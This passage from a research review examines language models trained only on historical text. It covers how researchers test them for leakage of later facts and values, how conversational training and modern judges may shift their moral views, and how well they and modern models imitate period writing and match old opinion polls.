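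BPB stands for bits per byte. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum of −ln *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Dividing by ln 2 converts the sum into bits, so a token with a probability of one half adds one bit. A byte is roughly one character of English. Dividing by the number of bytes corrects for length and allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. For example, a 100-character description with an NLL of 83.2 comes to about 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. A higher figure means the model predicted the text less well.

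The table gives average surprise in bits per byte. GPT-1900 is a separate project from GPT-1914, with text from before 1900.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |

A plot by decade shows that surprise starts to rise shortly before each model's cutoff and stays higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stays roughly level throughout. Levine and colleagues got a similar result for Talkie-1930 using nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the New York Times. Surprise increased for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

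This is good evidence that the models learned much less about later events than about earlier ones. But an average over hundreds of events can hide the few that a model did learn about. Surprise also depends on wording. A description of a moon landing or a computer virus contains word combinations that no old book would use, so it would surprise a model whatever the model had learned about the event.

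### Asking the models what they know

Luo and colleagues therefore also ran their recall test on events from after each model's cutoff. The models had done poorly on this test for events from their own periods. The test covered 1,744 events in all, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite marked the answers. The strict standard again required the right year and another correct detail, while the relaxed standard required only the detail. The figures are percentages of events.

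| Conversational model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TypewriterLM, small training set | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, large training set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The percentages after the cutoff are tiny. For TypewriterLM, 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. But the test can detect a leak only if the model can recall what it has read. TimeCapsuleLLM could not fully answer any question about its own period, so its failure to answer questions about later events is very weak evidence that its training text is free of later material. TypewriterLM also failed on most events from before 1914, so its training text may contain later material that doesn't show up in its answers.

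Later books can also help a model answer questions about earlier events, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose TypewriterLM correctly describes Parliament's abolition of colonial slavery in 1833. It could have learned this from a speech of the time or from a misdated book from 1960. The answer would count as correct either way, but the 1960 book would probably give different reasons why slavery was wrong.

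### A Chinese model with known contamination

Such tests can miss contamination even when the model's builder knows about it. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on 12,262 books in Classical Chinese, selected as written before 1840, the year Chinese historians conventionally treat as the start of modern history.

The digital collections that Liu used do not record when books were written. At first, Liu assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557, because his surname is written with the same character. The resulting collection contained only scattered text from after 1644, some of it from as late as the twentieth century. When Liu gave the model a list of reigns ending with the one current in 1840, its most likely continuation was the next reign, which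 began in 1851.

For the second attempt, Liu had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sort most of the books by probable date of composition. Liu then used cleaning rules to remove paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, publishers or scholars. Because the rules targeted those names, their absence would not show that the text was clean, so Liu searched for other signs of later writing. One medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Several books had prefaces from the 1840s, and at least four whole books may have been written after 1840.

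Some passages are hard for any model to predict, so Liu also divided Lüshi-1840's surprise at a set of historical annals by a modern model's surprise at the same passages. This ratio rose 38%, from 0.96 for events up to 1820 to 1.33 for events after 1840. When Liu compared modern models with each other in the same way, the ratio barely rose.

The ratio had been rising slowly since the 1770s and rose faster from the 1820s, well before the cutoff. Court records dominate the later part of Liu's collection, and they stop in 1820 because officials did not compile the next reign's records until 1856. A model of 1840 trained on surviving books will therefore lack much of what a well-informed official of 1840 knew about recent years. The same could be true of moral debates if the participants published their letters and memoirs decades later.

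None of Liu's tests on the finished model detected the later notes, prefaces and books. A comparison of smaller models confirmed that surprise partly measures style. The annals for the years after 1840 were 17% more surprising to a model trained on books up to 1644 than to one trained on books up to 1840, though neither was trained on text about those years. The second model was more familiar with the dynasty's official prose.

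Liu asked no moral questions, and Lüshi-1840 has had no conversational training. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) have had none either. They learned from Polish text written before 1918 and can only continue a passage. Leaving out conversational training removes one source of modern influence, but users then cannot ask the model a question and expect an answer.

### Teaching an old model to converse

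Most users want a model they can talk to, so Yakura and colleagues require the date boundary to hold in the system people use, not only in the base model. One way to attempt this is to filter out modern training examples that contain later facts. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which built models for economic research, used a small modern model to keep only "timeless" examples. The small model was instructed to reject an example only if it stated facts that might go out of date.

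A filter that checks for dates, events and famous names is a sensible way to keep next year's share prices out of a model, but it would not keep out modern values. An answer that advises parents to reason with a disobedient child rather than smack him contains none of these things. It would pass the filter and teach a model of 1913 something closer to the parenting advice of 2020.

Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made examples for Talkie-1930 and trained it to converse in three stages:

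1. They took questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. They wrote prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, and had Talkie produce answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and a method called direct preference optimisation made the preferred ones more likely and the others less so. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
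3. They fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

The judging in the second stage could change a model's values without adding modern words. Suppose Talkie gives two answers when asked whether a wife must obey her husband. One says flatly that she must. The other says that she should, but that a good husband rarely commands and that respectable people differ on the point. Both could have appeared in print in 1890. If the judge rates the second as more helpful, training makes answers like it more common. After many such choices, the model may be much more even-handed than the books it learned from, and a search for anachronistic words would not detect the change.

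Levine and colleagues accept that learning from a modern judge "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". Their example is stylistic. A smaller version spoke in lists after this training, like a web article. They asked the judge to rate how well Talkie followed instructions, not whether its ethics were acceptable, and they did not measure the effect on its moral views. They hope eventually to use their own models, trained on period text, as judges.

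In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues tested Talkie before and after conversational training by checking whether it gave a higher probability to authentic period answers than to wrong or anachronistic ones. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 25.1% on questions of knowledge and inference, but barely changed on questions that called for a passage of period writing, from 24.9% to 23.8%. This comparison cannot distinguish a change in the model's values from a change in the form of answer it tends to give.

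### A rule about words

Luo and colleagues designed a stricter method for TypewriterLM. They built each training response from a passage written before the cutoff, and a program rejected any response with a word that was neither in the passage nor on a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Numbers also had to appear in the passage. The program made some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

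An invented passage from an old manual for tradesmen reads, "A master may strike his apprentice for lying, but he should not strike the boy in anger." The rule would treat three possible responses as follows.

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| A master should not strike the boy in anger. | Accepted |
| A master should not harm a child. | Rejected, because "harm" and "child" are not in the passage |
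| A master should not strike his apprentice. | Accepted, although the passage permits it for lying |

The rule excludes the modern-sounding answer about harming a child, and a model trained this way has little chance to learn words such as "trauma" or "consent culture". But the last response reverses part of the author's verdict using only his own words. A rule about vocabulary can't be used to check whether a response keeps the qualifications essential to the original view.

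The selection of responses could also have introduced modern judgments. Luo and colleagues had a language model rank candidate responses by quality and by how well they made sense on their own, and kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote a question for each response, and people checked the questions for knowledge from later periods. A passage that defends flogging by quoting Scripture may make less sense on its own to a modern judge than one that recommends kindness. If so, the ranking would favour the second passage, even though both are authentic.

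To get more examples, the researchers trained TypewriterLM's base model to write questions like those 1,000. A language model checked the results for coherence, leaving 287,860 pairs. The period-trained model therefore wrote most of the questions, but it had learned from Claude what a question should look like. Questions carry moral assumptions too. A passage about how a planter housed his slaves could answer "How should a planter provide for his people?" or "How did planters treat the enslaved?", and each question would train the model for a different kind of questioner.

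The safest and smallest part of the training set consists of 30 dialogues, half from catechisms and literary conversations and half from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864, in which the replies are the speakers' own words.

Requiring the words of each training response to come from an old text seems to reduce a model's ability only a little. GPT-1900 was trained on answers that a modern model wrote freely, yet a modern judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time. Conversational training also didn't noticeably increase factual leakage, since TypewriterLM's base model already leaked facts about 0.4% of later events under the relaxed standard. For anyone who wants a period's moral reasoning, this method is safer than Talkie's because it at least guarantees that the wording is old. Neither team has shown that its method preserves the old texts' verdicts and reasons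 unchanged.

### Which year the model speaks from

A model trained on perfectly filtered text could still mix decades. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the copies of Talkie-1930 Breen questioned gave a median year near 1860. Asked for the American president, one copy might name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another named James Buchanan and added that people expected Abraham Lincoln to succeed him, an answer that fits only the winter of 1860–61.

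The blogger Simon Willison found the same thing by accident. He asked Talkie to use a computer graphics format to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and it replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860".

Moral discussion changed a great deal in the 70 years between 1860 and 1930. In 1860 slavery was legal in fifteen American states, and a writer could discuss a master's duties as a practical matter, but by 1930 the same discussion would have been about history. A user who asks Talkie what a master owes his servants has no easy way of knowing which decade the answer comes from, and Talkie can't identify the decade either. According to David Duvenaud, one of its creators, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, the model has no standing instruction about the date and is not capable enough to work out its own cutoff.

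The date near 1860 may come more from conversational training than from the main training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that modern base models give varying answers when asked the year, and settle on one only during conversational training. When they shifted all the years in the conversational examples, the model's stated year shifted too. The year implied by a model's verb tenses comes instead from the main training text, and prompts could hardly change it. In 13 base models, it fell on average within about ten months of the date when that text ends.

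Talkie's conversational training included an etiquette manual from 1859. Breen thinks that the base model captures the 1920s well, but that manuals like this one made the conversational version sound more like polite late-Victorian society. If he is right, the choice of manuals affects the model's manners and perhaps the moral views it expresses, even though every manual is authentic. Applying the tense test to the base model would help show whether he is right. Breen suggests training other versions on different material, such as court transcripts, so that the model picks up the habits of witnesses and defendants rather than those of etiquette writers.

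The wording of a prompt also changes which period the answer reflects. When Breen asked Talkie for poems, capitalizing "Discoveries" was apparently enough to produce something like Tennyson, while more modern phrasing produced a poem labelled as coming from the New York Times. Wording could affect answers to moral questions in the same way. A question about "fallen women" may get an answer from an earlier decade than one about "unmarried mothers", and someone comparing the two answers could mistake the difference for a disagreement within one period.

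Talkie's answers about who is speaking are no more stable. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen strengthened or reversed the influence of single neurons, the model's small computing units, and asked it who it was. The replies included an Egyptian cleanser of sins and a water-hen. He warns that these changes can push a model outside its normal range, and that a striking first-person reply does not prove a stable identity. Many copies had described a male Londoner to Breen, but he too is a common answer rather than a fixed character whose moral views a researcher could study.

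### What a test for moral leakage would need

Luo and colleagues say that their tests may miss social values from after 1913, since finding them would require researchers to elicit specific answers and judge them. Judging is hard because moral views can rarely be dated as clearly as events. If a model with a 1913 cutoff describes the founding of Czechoslovakia, later text has leaked in. But if it says that women should have the vote, it may be drawing on text from before the cutoff, since suffragists already argued for this and New Zealand had let women vote since 1893.

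A single answer in favour of votes for women does not prove that modern views have entered a model trained on old text. It would be more suspicious if the model gave that answer far more often than its books do, or gave a reason that no book of the time contains. A test therefore needs a record of the views in the training text. Historians could note the verdict and reasons in a sample of dated passages on women's suffrage and in several hundred of the model's answers, without knowing which were which. A modern language model would be a poor substitute for the historians because it might treat a modern reason as common sense and fail to flag it.

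The test should give the base model and the conversational model the same openings to complete. If the base model's reasons match those in the books and the conversational model's do not, the conversational training probably caused the difference. If the base model's reasons already differ from those in the books, the researchers should look for later documents in its training text.

Researchers would also need to show that the test can detect a leak. Liu did this for knowledge of events by training a second small model on the same books plus later court records and 113 other late books, which together made up about 2.7% of the text. The increase in relative surprise after the cutoff fell from 33% to 16%, so the measure responded to the added texts. For moral views, researchers could add known amounts of sermons and advice columns from the 1960s to a collection that ends in 1913, and see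 how much they must add before the historians notice a difference. Without that step, a model might pass because it is free of leaks or because the test is too weak to find any, as the recall test was for TimeCapsuleLLM.

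## Which models write most convincingly from within a period?

A model could pass every test for leakage and still write nothing that a person of its period would have written. *Chronologic*, the benchmark by Underwood and colleagues for English-language writing of 1831–1930, scores models in two ways. Talkie-1930 leads when researchers measure the probability each model assigns to possible answers, but recent commercial models are far ahead when the models write their own answers.

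### Questions with answers from old books

Psychologists can compare a simulated present-day American with real ones, but no one can question a textbook author from 1895. Underwood and colleagues therefore took the correct answers from the writing of the time. They based 866 questions on 187 texts, including textbooks, novels, encyclopedias, magazines and religious periodicals.

Each question comes with a description of its source's date, genre and author, because people of the same era disagreed, as Basu and the British officials did about Macaulay's part in Indian education. Another question is about what can be affirmed about the soul after death, and its source is *The Theosophical Forum*, a New York periodical of 1903. Theosophists believed in reincarnation. The authentic answer is that the personality retreats at death into the germ from which the body grew, and that another body will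 probably grow from that germ unless the person's deeds have destroyed its vitality. One wrong answer is that a man's character at the moment of death decides his immortal destiny. Some wrong answers are correct when the researchers ask the same question about a different text.

This example is closely related to morality, since the two doctrines give people different reasons to behave well. Information about what "people in 1903" believed would not be enough to determine which reason a model should give.

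Some questions are about facts as an author of the time would have known them. A few have no answer, such as one about the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. That antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so the model should reply that it has insufficient information. For other questions, the model must fill in a clause missing from a passage. For the hardest, it must write a whole passage, or a line of dialogue that suits a character in a novel.

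For each question, the researchers also collected wrong answers. Some are real passages from other books, some reverse the meaning of the authentic answer, and some are imitations by modern models.

The benchmark's answers are based on published writing, so they mainly reflect the educated people who did most of the publishing. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very difficult to build. Two-thirds of the questions also come from the last 50 years of the century, so the results are less informative about the 1840s than about the 1900s.

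### Which answers a model finds probable

In likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The researchers give it the description and the question, then calculate how probable it finds each of the possible answers. As with the measure of surprise in the leakage tests, the calculation adds up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, but here it divides the sum by the number of tokens, *n*:

(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

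If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 to the two tokens of one answer, their average log probability is −1.15. If it assigns 0.1 and 0.2 to the two tokens of another answer, the average is −1.96, so the first answer ranks higher. The model is correct when the authentic answer ranks highest.

Talkie-1930's base model led in every category. The most useful comparison is with its modern twin, which the developers trained on 260 billion tokens of web text, according to their model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*). On questions that called for a passage of period writing, Talkie preferred the authentic answer 24.9% of the time and the twin 13.6%. On knowledge and inference questions, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model more than five times their size, preferred the authentic passage only 8.8% of the time.

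Levine and colleagues had found that the twin scored higher on average on standard tests, so greater general ability can't explain Talkie's lead. That lead must come from the old text, which makes this result the best experimental evidence so far for training on period writing.

Style explains part of Talkie's lead. Some modern models did worse than random guessing on the longer answers because they assigned higher probability to wrong answers in modern-sounding prose than to authentic ones. But style matters less in a short factual answer such as "Duke of Anjou", and Talkie led on those questions too.

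A model that did very well on this measure could help historians study moral norms directly. Underwood and colleagues imagine taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and changing the description to see how the advice's probability varies by date, country or genre. This might show that novelists already treated some behavior as normal while conduct books still condemned it. The experiment would need a much better model than Talkie, which picks the authentic passage only a quarter of the time.

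### Scoring what a model writes

In free generation, the model writes its own answer and another model judges it. For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the answer with the authentic one without being told which is which. The answer passes if the judge prefers it or calls a tie. In checks with answers of known quality, the judge passed 2.7% of the bad ones and rejected 4.2% of the good ones.

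The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for a passage, draw too many partly right answers to be graded simply pass or fail. Underwood and colleagues note that even human experts cannot confidently judge how well such an answer fits its context when they see it alone. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore compares two answers at a time and chooses the one that fits better. It makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

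The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches, turns these choices into a strength, θ, for each answer:

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Two equally strong answers each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%.

One question, from an 1861 book on coastal defence by the American army engineer John Barnard, is what use the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns were if rifled guns were going to replace them. The two authentic passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. An imitation by Claude Opus 5 scored 1.34, so the judge found it almost as good as the weaker authentic passage. Human editors had also marked the imitation as partly acceptable. A British passage from 1873 scored −2.33.

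GPT-4o's answer to this question had a strength of −1.65. The formula gives it about a 66% chance of beating the British passage, but less than a 5% chance of beating the weaker authentic one. GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Underwood and colleagues suspect that this phrase counted against it, because it treats the eventual success of rifled guns as settled. A model makes the same mistake when it voices a mill owner who doesn't quite believe his own warnings of ruin.

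In the last step, the researchers measure how far an answer falls below the average authentic one and convert that distance to a score from 0 to 100, with an average authentic answer set at 90. GPT-4o's answer about the guns scored 15.9.

The table gives scores for some of the models. The last column shows how closely the style matches authentic prose of the requested date, according to a program that estimates when a passage was written.

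| Model | Written passages | Missing clauses | Knowledge and inference | Style of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 12.6 | 1.5 | 20.3 | 54.4 |
| Talkie-1930, conversational | 32.9 | 6.3 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 53.8 | 38.9 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
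| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

To test whether people agree with the passage scores, the researchers asked six readers to choose between pairs of answers to 90 questions. The readers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the scoring method 68.9% of the time. Many of the pairs were deliberately close, so low agreement was to be expected. Every 10-point gap between two models adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring one. A reader would therefore choose GPT-5.6's passage over conversational Talkie's about 69% of the time.

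### What the lead of the modern models shows

These results favour asking a modern model to write as someone from the period, at least for users who want to read an answer rather than study probabilities. GPT-6 Astra matches the style of a requested date better than Talkie does, although Talkie's training included nothing written after 1930 apart from some text that leaked in and its conversational training. Talkie's training text covers many decades, and nothing in that training ensures that it can tell them apart.

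But the comparison doesn't show that old text makes a model write worse. Talkie is a small model, and its score of 6.3 for missing clauses suggests that it often failed to follow the instructions. A fair test would compare its written answers with those of its web-trained twin after the same conversational training, but Underwood and colleagues report no such result. Talkie did score higher than GPT-4o for written passages, 32.9 against 26.0, but a gap reliably predicts readers' preferences only when it reaches about 11 points.

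Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples based on books of the period had mixed effects. Its prose became much harder to tell from authentic writing, and its score for passages rose by about 10 points, but it got far worse at filling in missing clauses. A fine-tuned model might therefore sound more convincing but be less able to follow an argument.

The modern models have also improved quickly. The score for written passages rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 two years later. Experiments on GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

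When GPT-5.4 was given the wrong descriptions, its score fell most for written passages, from 68.0 to 54.3. This supports the advice to specify a speaker's date, genre and social position, since these details matter most when the model has to write at length. But even with the wrong description, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4.1 with the right one, so much of its success must come from general skill at writing old-fashioned prose.

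The argument from reflection is based on another of these experiments, in which reasoning models could usually recognise their own weak answers. Research from 2024 had instead found that models were better at producing text than at understanding it. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise, or because learning to reason changed what models are good at.

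None of these scores measures moral views alone. The judge picks the answer that fits the context better, and a wrong moral view is only one of many reasons an answer might fit badly. On the harder questions that included a passage with its meaning reversed, the judge preferred that passage to the model's answer 44% of the time. Period prose can evidently win a comparison while stating the opposite of what the author thought. On whether a master may flog a servant, for example, the judge might prefer an answer with the wrong moral view because its prose sounded right for the period.

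Underwood and colleagues also did not score any of Anthropic's models, because both judges are Claude models and might favour others from the same company.

### Thees, thous and pious women

A gap of nearly 20 points still separates the best models from authentic writing. When Underwood and colleagues read the answers, they found that models exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from present-day norms. In the models' versions of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in the real novels would have said "you". Female characters may also become exaggeratedly pious. The researchers call this "Wardour Street" style, a Victorian insult that refers to a London street known for imitation antiques. They give these as examples and do not count how often they occur.

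False piety changes a character's reasons, while false archaism mostly spoils the style. Suppose a user asks a model to play the mistress of an English household in 1861. She has dismissed a maid for stealing and must decide whether to recommend her to another family. A caricature might refuse because the girl has sinned and must repent. Isabella Beeton, in her *Book of Household Management*, published that year, also advised strict justice that would lead to a refusal, but her reason was that it was unfair to another lady to recommend a servant one would not keep. The pious answer would pass any check for anachronism, because many people in 1861 did talk about sin, and it might please a reader who expects Victorians to sound like that.

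A character can be strongly marked without being a caricature. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang call an answer a caricature only if it makes the persona easier to identify and does so by exaggerating the persona's defining traits. They note that opinions on some topics do differ greatly between groups. A bishop who quotes Scripture even when ordering a new roof is probably a caricature, but one who mentions God in a sermon is not.

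### Measuring exaggeration with living people

No polls survive from 1861, so nobody can measure how much more pious a simulated Victorian woman is than the real ones were. Researchers can compare simulated people with real ones who are alive today, and their results directly concern moral attitudes, though only present-day ones.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the profiles of real people who had answered American and international surveys, and asked the models to answer as those people. The researchers then measured how far a social label, such as a person's political views, determined the answer:

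η² = variation between groups / total variation

The result is 0 if the groups have the same average answer, and 1 if everybody within a group answers alike and the groups differ. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among real Americans but 60% to 69% among the simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one, and often more, so a more capable model may still make its Victorians too pious.

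In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) help explain why. They built 14,000 personas, each from the survey answers of one real European, and compared how the person and the persona answered 15 other questions. The persona's traits accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the people's. The models came close to the typical answer for someone with those traits, but their answers correlated only weakly with the actual person's (0.28 and 0.26). Asking a model repeatedly did not help much, because its answers varied far less between runs than answers vary between people with the same traits.

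If models treat people from the past in the same way, a hundred requests to speak as a Manchester mill owner of 1840 will produce similar defences of long working hours. The views of John Fielden, a mill owner who campaigned for a shorter day, will not appear by chance. A user who wants the disagreements within a period has to write them into the prompts.

More detail in the prompt can also make personas too alike. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated people from several countries with four fairly small open-weight models. When the prompt named only the country, the simulated differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. With long profiles that covered beliefs, personality and lifestyle, they were only 14% to 59%. But the researchers drew the traits in those profiles from the same list for every country, which would tend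 to make the countries look alike. For a historical persona, this suggests that a bare label such as "a Victorian" encourages caricature, and that any added details need to come from the period, because generic ones could make a Victorian sound like everybody else.

Exaggeration may arise partly because models describe groups from the outside. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that when models are told to speak as members of a group, their answers tend to resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what its members say. For example, one of the wrong answers in the *Chronologic* question about the soul is consistent with theosophy but opens with "According to Theosophical doctrine". A believer writing for other believers probably wouldn't introduce her own faith that way.

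*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that human volunteers also exaggerated a group's real tendencies, to a moderate degree, when they guessed how it would respond to unfamiliar stimuli. The models' guesses did not reflect the group's real responses, and fine-tuning on real people's responses did not solve the problem.

A modern model has learned from many modern descriptions of Victorians, all written by outsiders to 1861. Supporters of period training can fairly argue that their models avoid this source of caricature. But Victorians also caricatured one another. A model trained on Victorian novels learns from far more text about comic servants than text by servants, so it could repeat the novelists' exaggerations. Nobody has yet measured whether Talkie caricatures less than its modern twin.

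### When models make different years too similar

Studies of recent decades have found the opposite error. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in two years between 1985 and 2022. They told six models the country and the year, and asked what share of people would choose each answer. The models usually understated the change. Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, for example, but Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar answers for both years. In 80% to 87% of the cases where opinion had moved noticeably, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the real answers from the same one of those years.

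Naming the year did not help much on average, but naming the earlier year improved the predictions when opinion had changed a lot. For large shifts in attitudes to family and life priorities, the models got the direction right 82% to 94% of the time, compared with about half the time for democracy and social inequality.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found something similar with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It used surveys from 40 countries on topics such as religious faith, obedience in children and which acts are justifiable. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured between 45% and 68% of the change. Four models were also tested on six countries that had turned back towards their earlier values, and they reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases.

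These findings are compatible with the evidence of caricature because Chen and colleagues compared social groups at about the same date, while Saha's and Daryani's teams compared the same country at different dates. The form of the question is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since Chen and colleagues found exaggeration even when they asked for the probability of each answer.

One possible explanation is that a model has a vivid stereotype of the Victorians and another of the present, with little to distinguish the decades in between. If so, it might make a schoolteacher of 1860 too severe and one of 1985 too modern. Nobody has tested whether the error changes direction between those dates, so a user who wants a schoolteacher of 1925 can't tell which way to correct the answer.

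## Do the moral verdicts match what people of the time thought?

Nobody has yet shown that the verdicts match. The most direct check comes from Yakura and colleagues, who tested whether talking with Talkie-1930 changes people's view of the past. They adapted their moral questions from old opinion surveys, and in an appendix they compare Talkie's verdicts with the original poll results. The two agreed on five of eight questions.

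### Twelve questions from old surveys

Yakura and colleagues chose twelve questions, eight from Gallup polls of 1936–1969 and four from the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' opinions since 1972. Each question had to make sense both to a model with no information from after 1930 and to a reader today. Each also had to ask for a moral judgment, which ruled out questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and questions about behaviour, such as whether someone went to church last week. The twelve questions cover contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, hitting children, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, gay teachers, women in high office, gun permits and married women's paid work.

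The researchers turned each question into a sentence for the model to complete. In 1936, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her. The researchers' version describes a married woman taking a paying job although her husband can support the household, and leaves blanks for a verdict and a reason. The sentence contains no moral words, so the judgment has to come from the model. The researchers prompted the model first for a one-word verdict and then for a reason. When they used the word "because" to get the reason, Talkie repeated its verdict. Small wording changes also affected the answers. Talkie completed "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant giving birth, until the researchers added "deliberately".

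They sampled 25 answers to each question from Talkie and from GPT-5.5, a modern model, and usually counted the side each model chose most often as its verdict. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie, for instance, called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful".

The choice of questions contributed to this large difference. For the General Social Survey, the researchers looked in each subject area for the question on which American opinion had moved furthest, so a model with modern views was likely to disagree with one with views from the past. The researchers did not ask GPT-5.5 to speak as a person of 1930, so the result compares only the two models' default views.

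In 94 of its first 300 answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose between two sides. Talkie's answers on euthanasia and on hitting children were split, so a single verdict on either topic hides some disagreement among its answers.

### Why five out of eight is weak evidence

A model that guessed at random would have an even chance of matching each poll. Eight guesses can turn out in 256 ways, and the number of ways to get five, six, seven or eight matches is 56, 28, 8 and 1:

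(56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 93 / 256 ≈ 36%

Guessing would do at least as well as Talkie's five out of eight about 36% of the time. Yakura and colleagues note that the 1962 abortion poll asked about a specific case, while their sentence was general. Without that question, Talkie's score is five out of seven, which guessing would equal or beat about 23% of the time. With only eight questions, Talkie would have needed at least seven matches to make luck an unlikely explanation.

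The totals do not even show that Talkie matched the polls better than GPT-5.5 did. The two models agreed on two of the twelve questions, and one or both of these could be among the eight from Gallup. Depending on which two questions they were, GPT-5.5 could have matched from one to five of the polls.

The polls are also a poor standard for this model because its training text ends in 1930 and the polls came six to 39 years later. Majority opinion can reverse in that time. Gallup reports that 18% of Americans approved of a married woman working in 1936 and 72% disapproved, while in 1969 55% approved and 40% disapproved. If Gallup had first asked this question in 1969, a model that gave the majority view of 1936 would have failed the test. The 1936 result may also differ from opinion in the 1920s, because mass unemployment gave people a new reason to object to households with two wages.

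The polls and the model also represent different people. Gallup questioned Americans, and its early samples included too few women, black people and southerners. Talkie was trained on many decades of English-language print, and the copies that Breen questioned often gave London as their location. Yakura and colleagues accept that no poll from the model's period exists, and treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice rather than a test of its accuracy.

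Their paper is also inconsistent about which version of Talkie gave the verdicts. The model was instruction-tuned according to one appendix but not according to another. This matters because Talkie's conversational training may have changed its moral views.

Even the poll results need checking. *Gallups galore*, a selection from Gallup's published volumes, gives the 1936 result as 18% yes and 82% no, perhaps because it counts the undecided as opposed. Both figures show a clear majority opposed, and according to PBS's *Women at Work*, that majority included most women as well as most men. But a test that compared percentages would have to establish which figure is right.

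A fairer test would use a model whose training data ends just before the poll. The data for one version of Ranke-4B ends in 1933, so researchers could compare that version with Gallup's polls from 1935 and 1936. Its training data could not include the results, and opinion would have had only a few years to change.

### Models trained on one decade or one century

Other researchers have fine-tuned modern models on text from successive periods to see whether the answers change as values did. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) used BookPAGE, a collection of 593 popular novels from 1950–2019, mostly bestsellers. They fine-tuned three models separately on each decade's novels and had every version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each. GPT-4 then sorted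 the completions by the kind of person they described. The table gives some results for Llama 3 70B, as percentages of completions.

| Person described | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A female chief executive | 8 | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| A woman engaged to a woman | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
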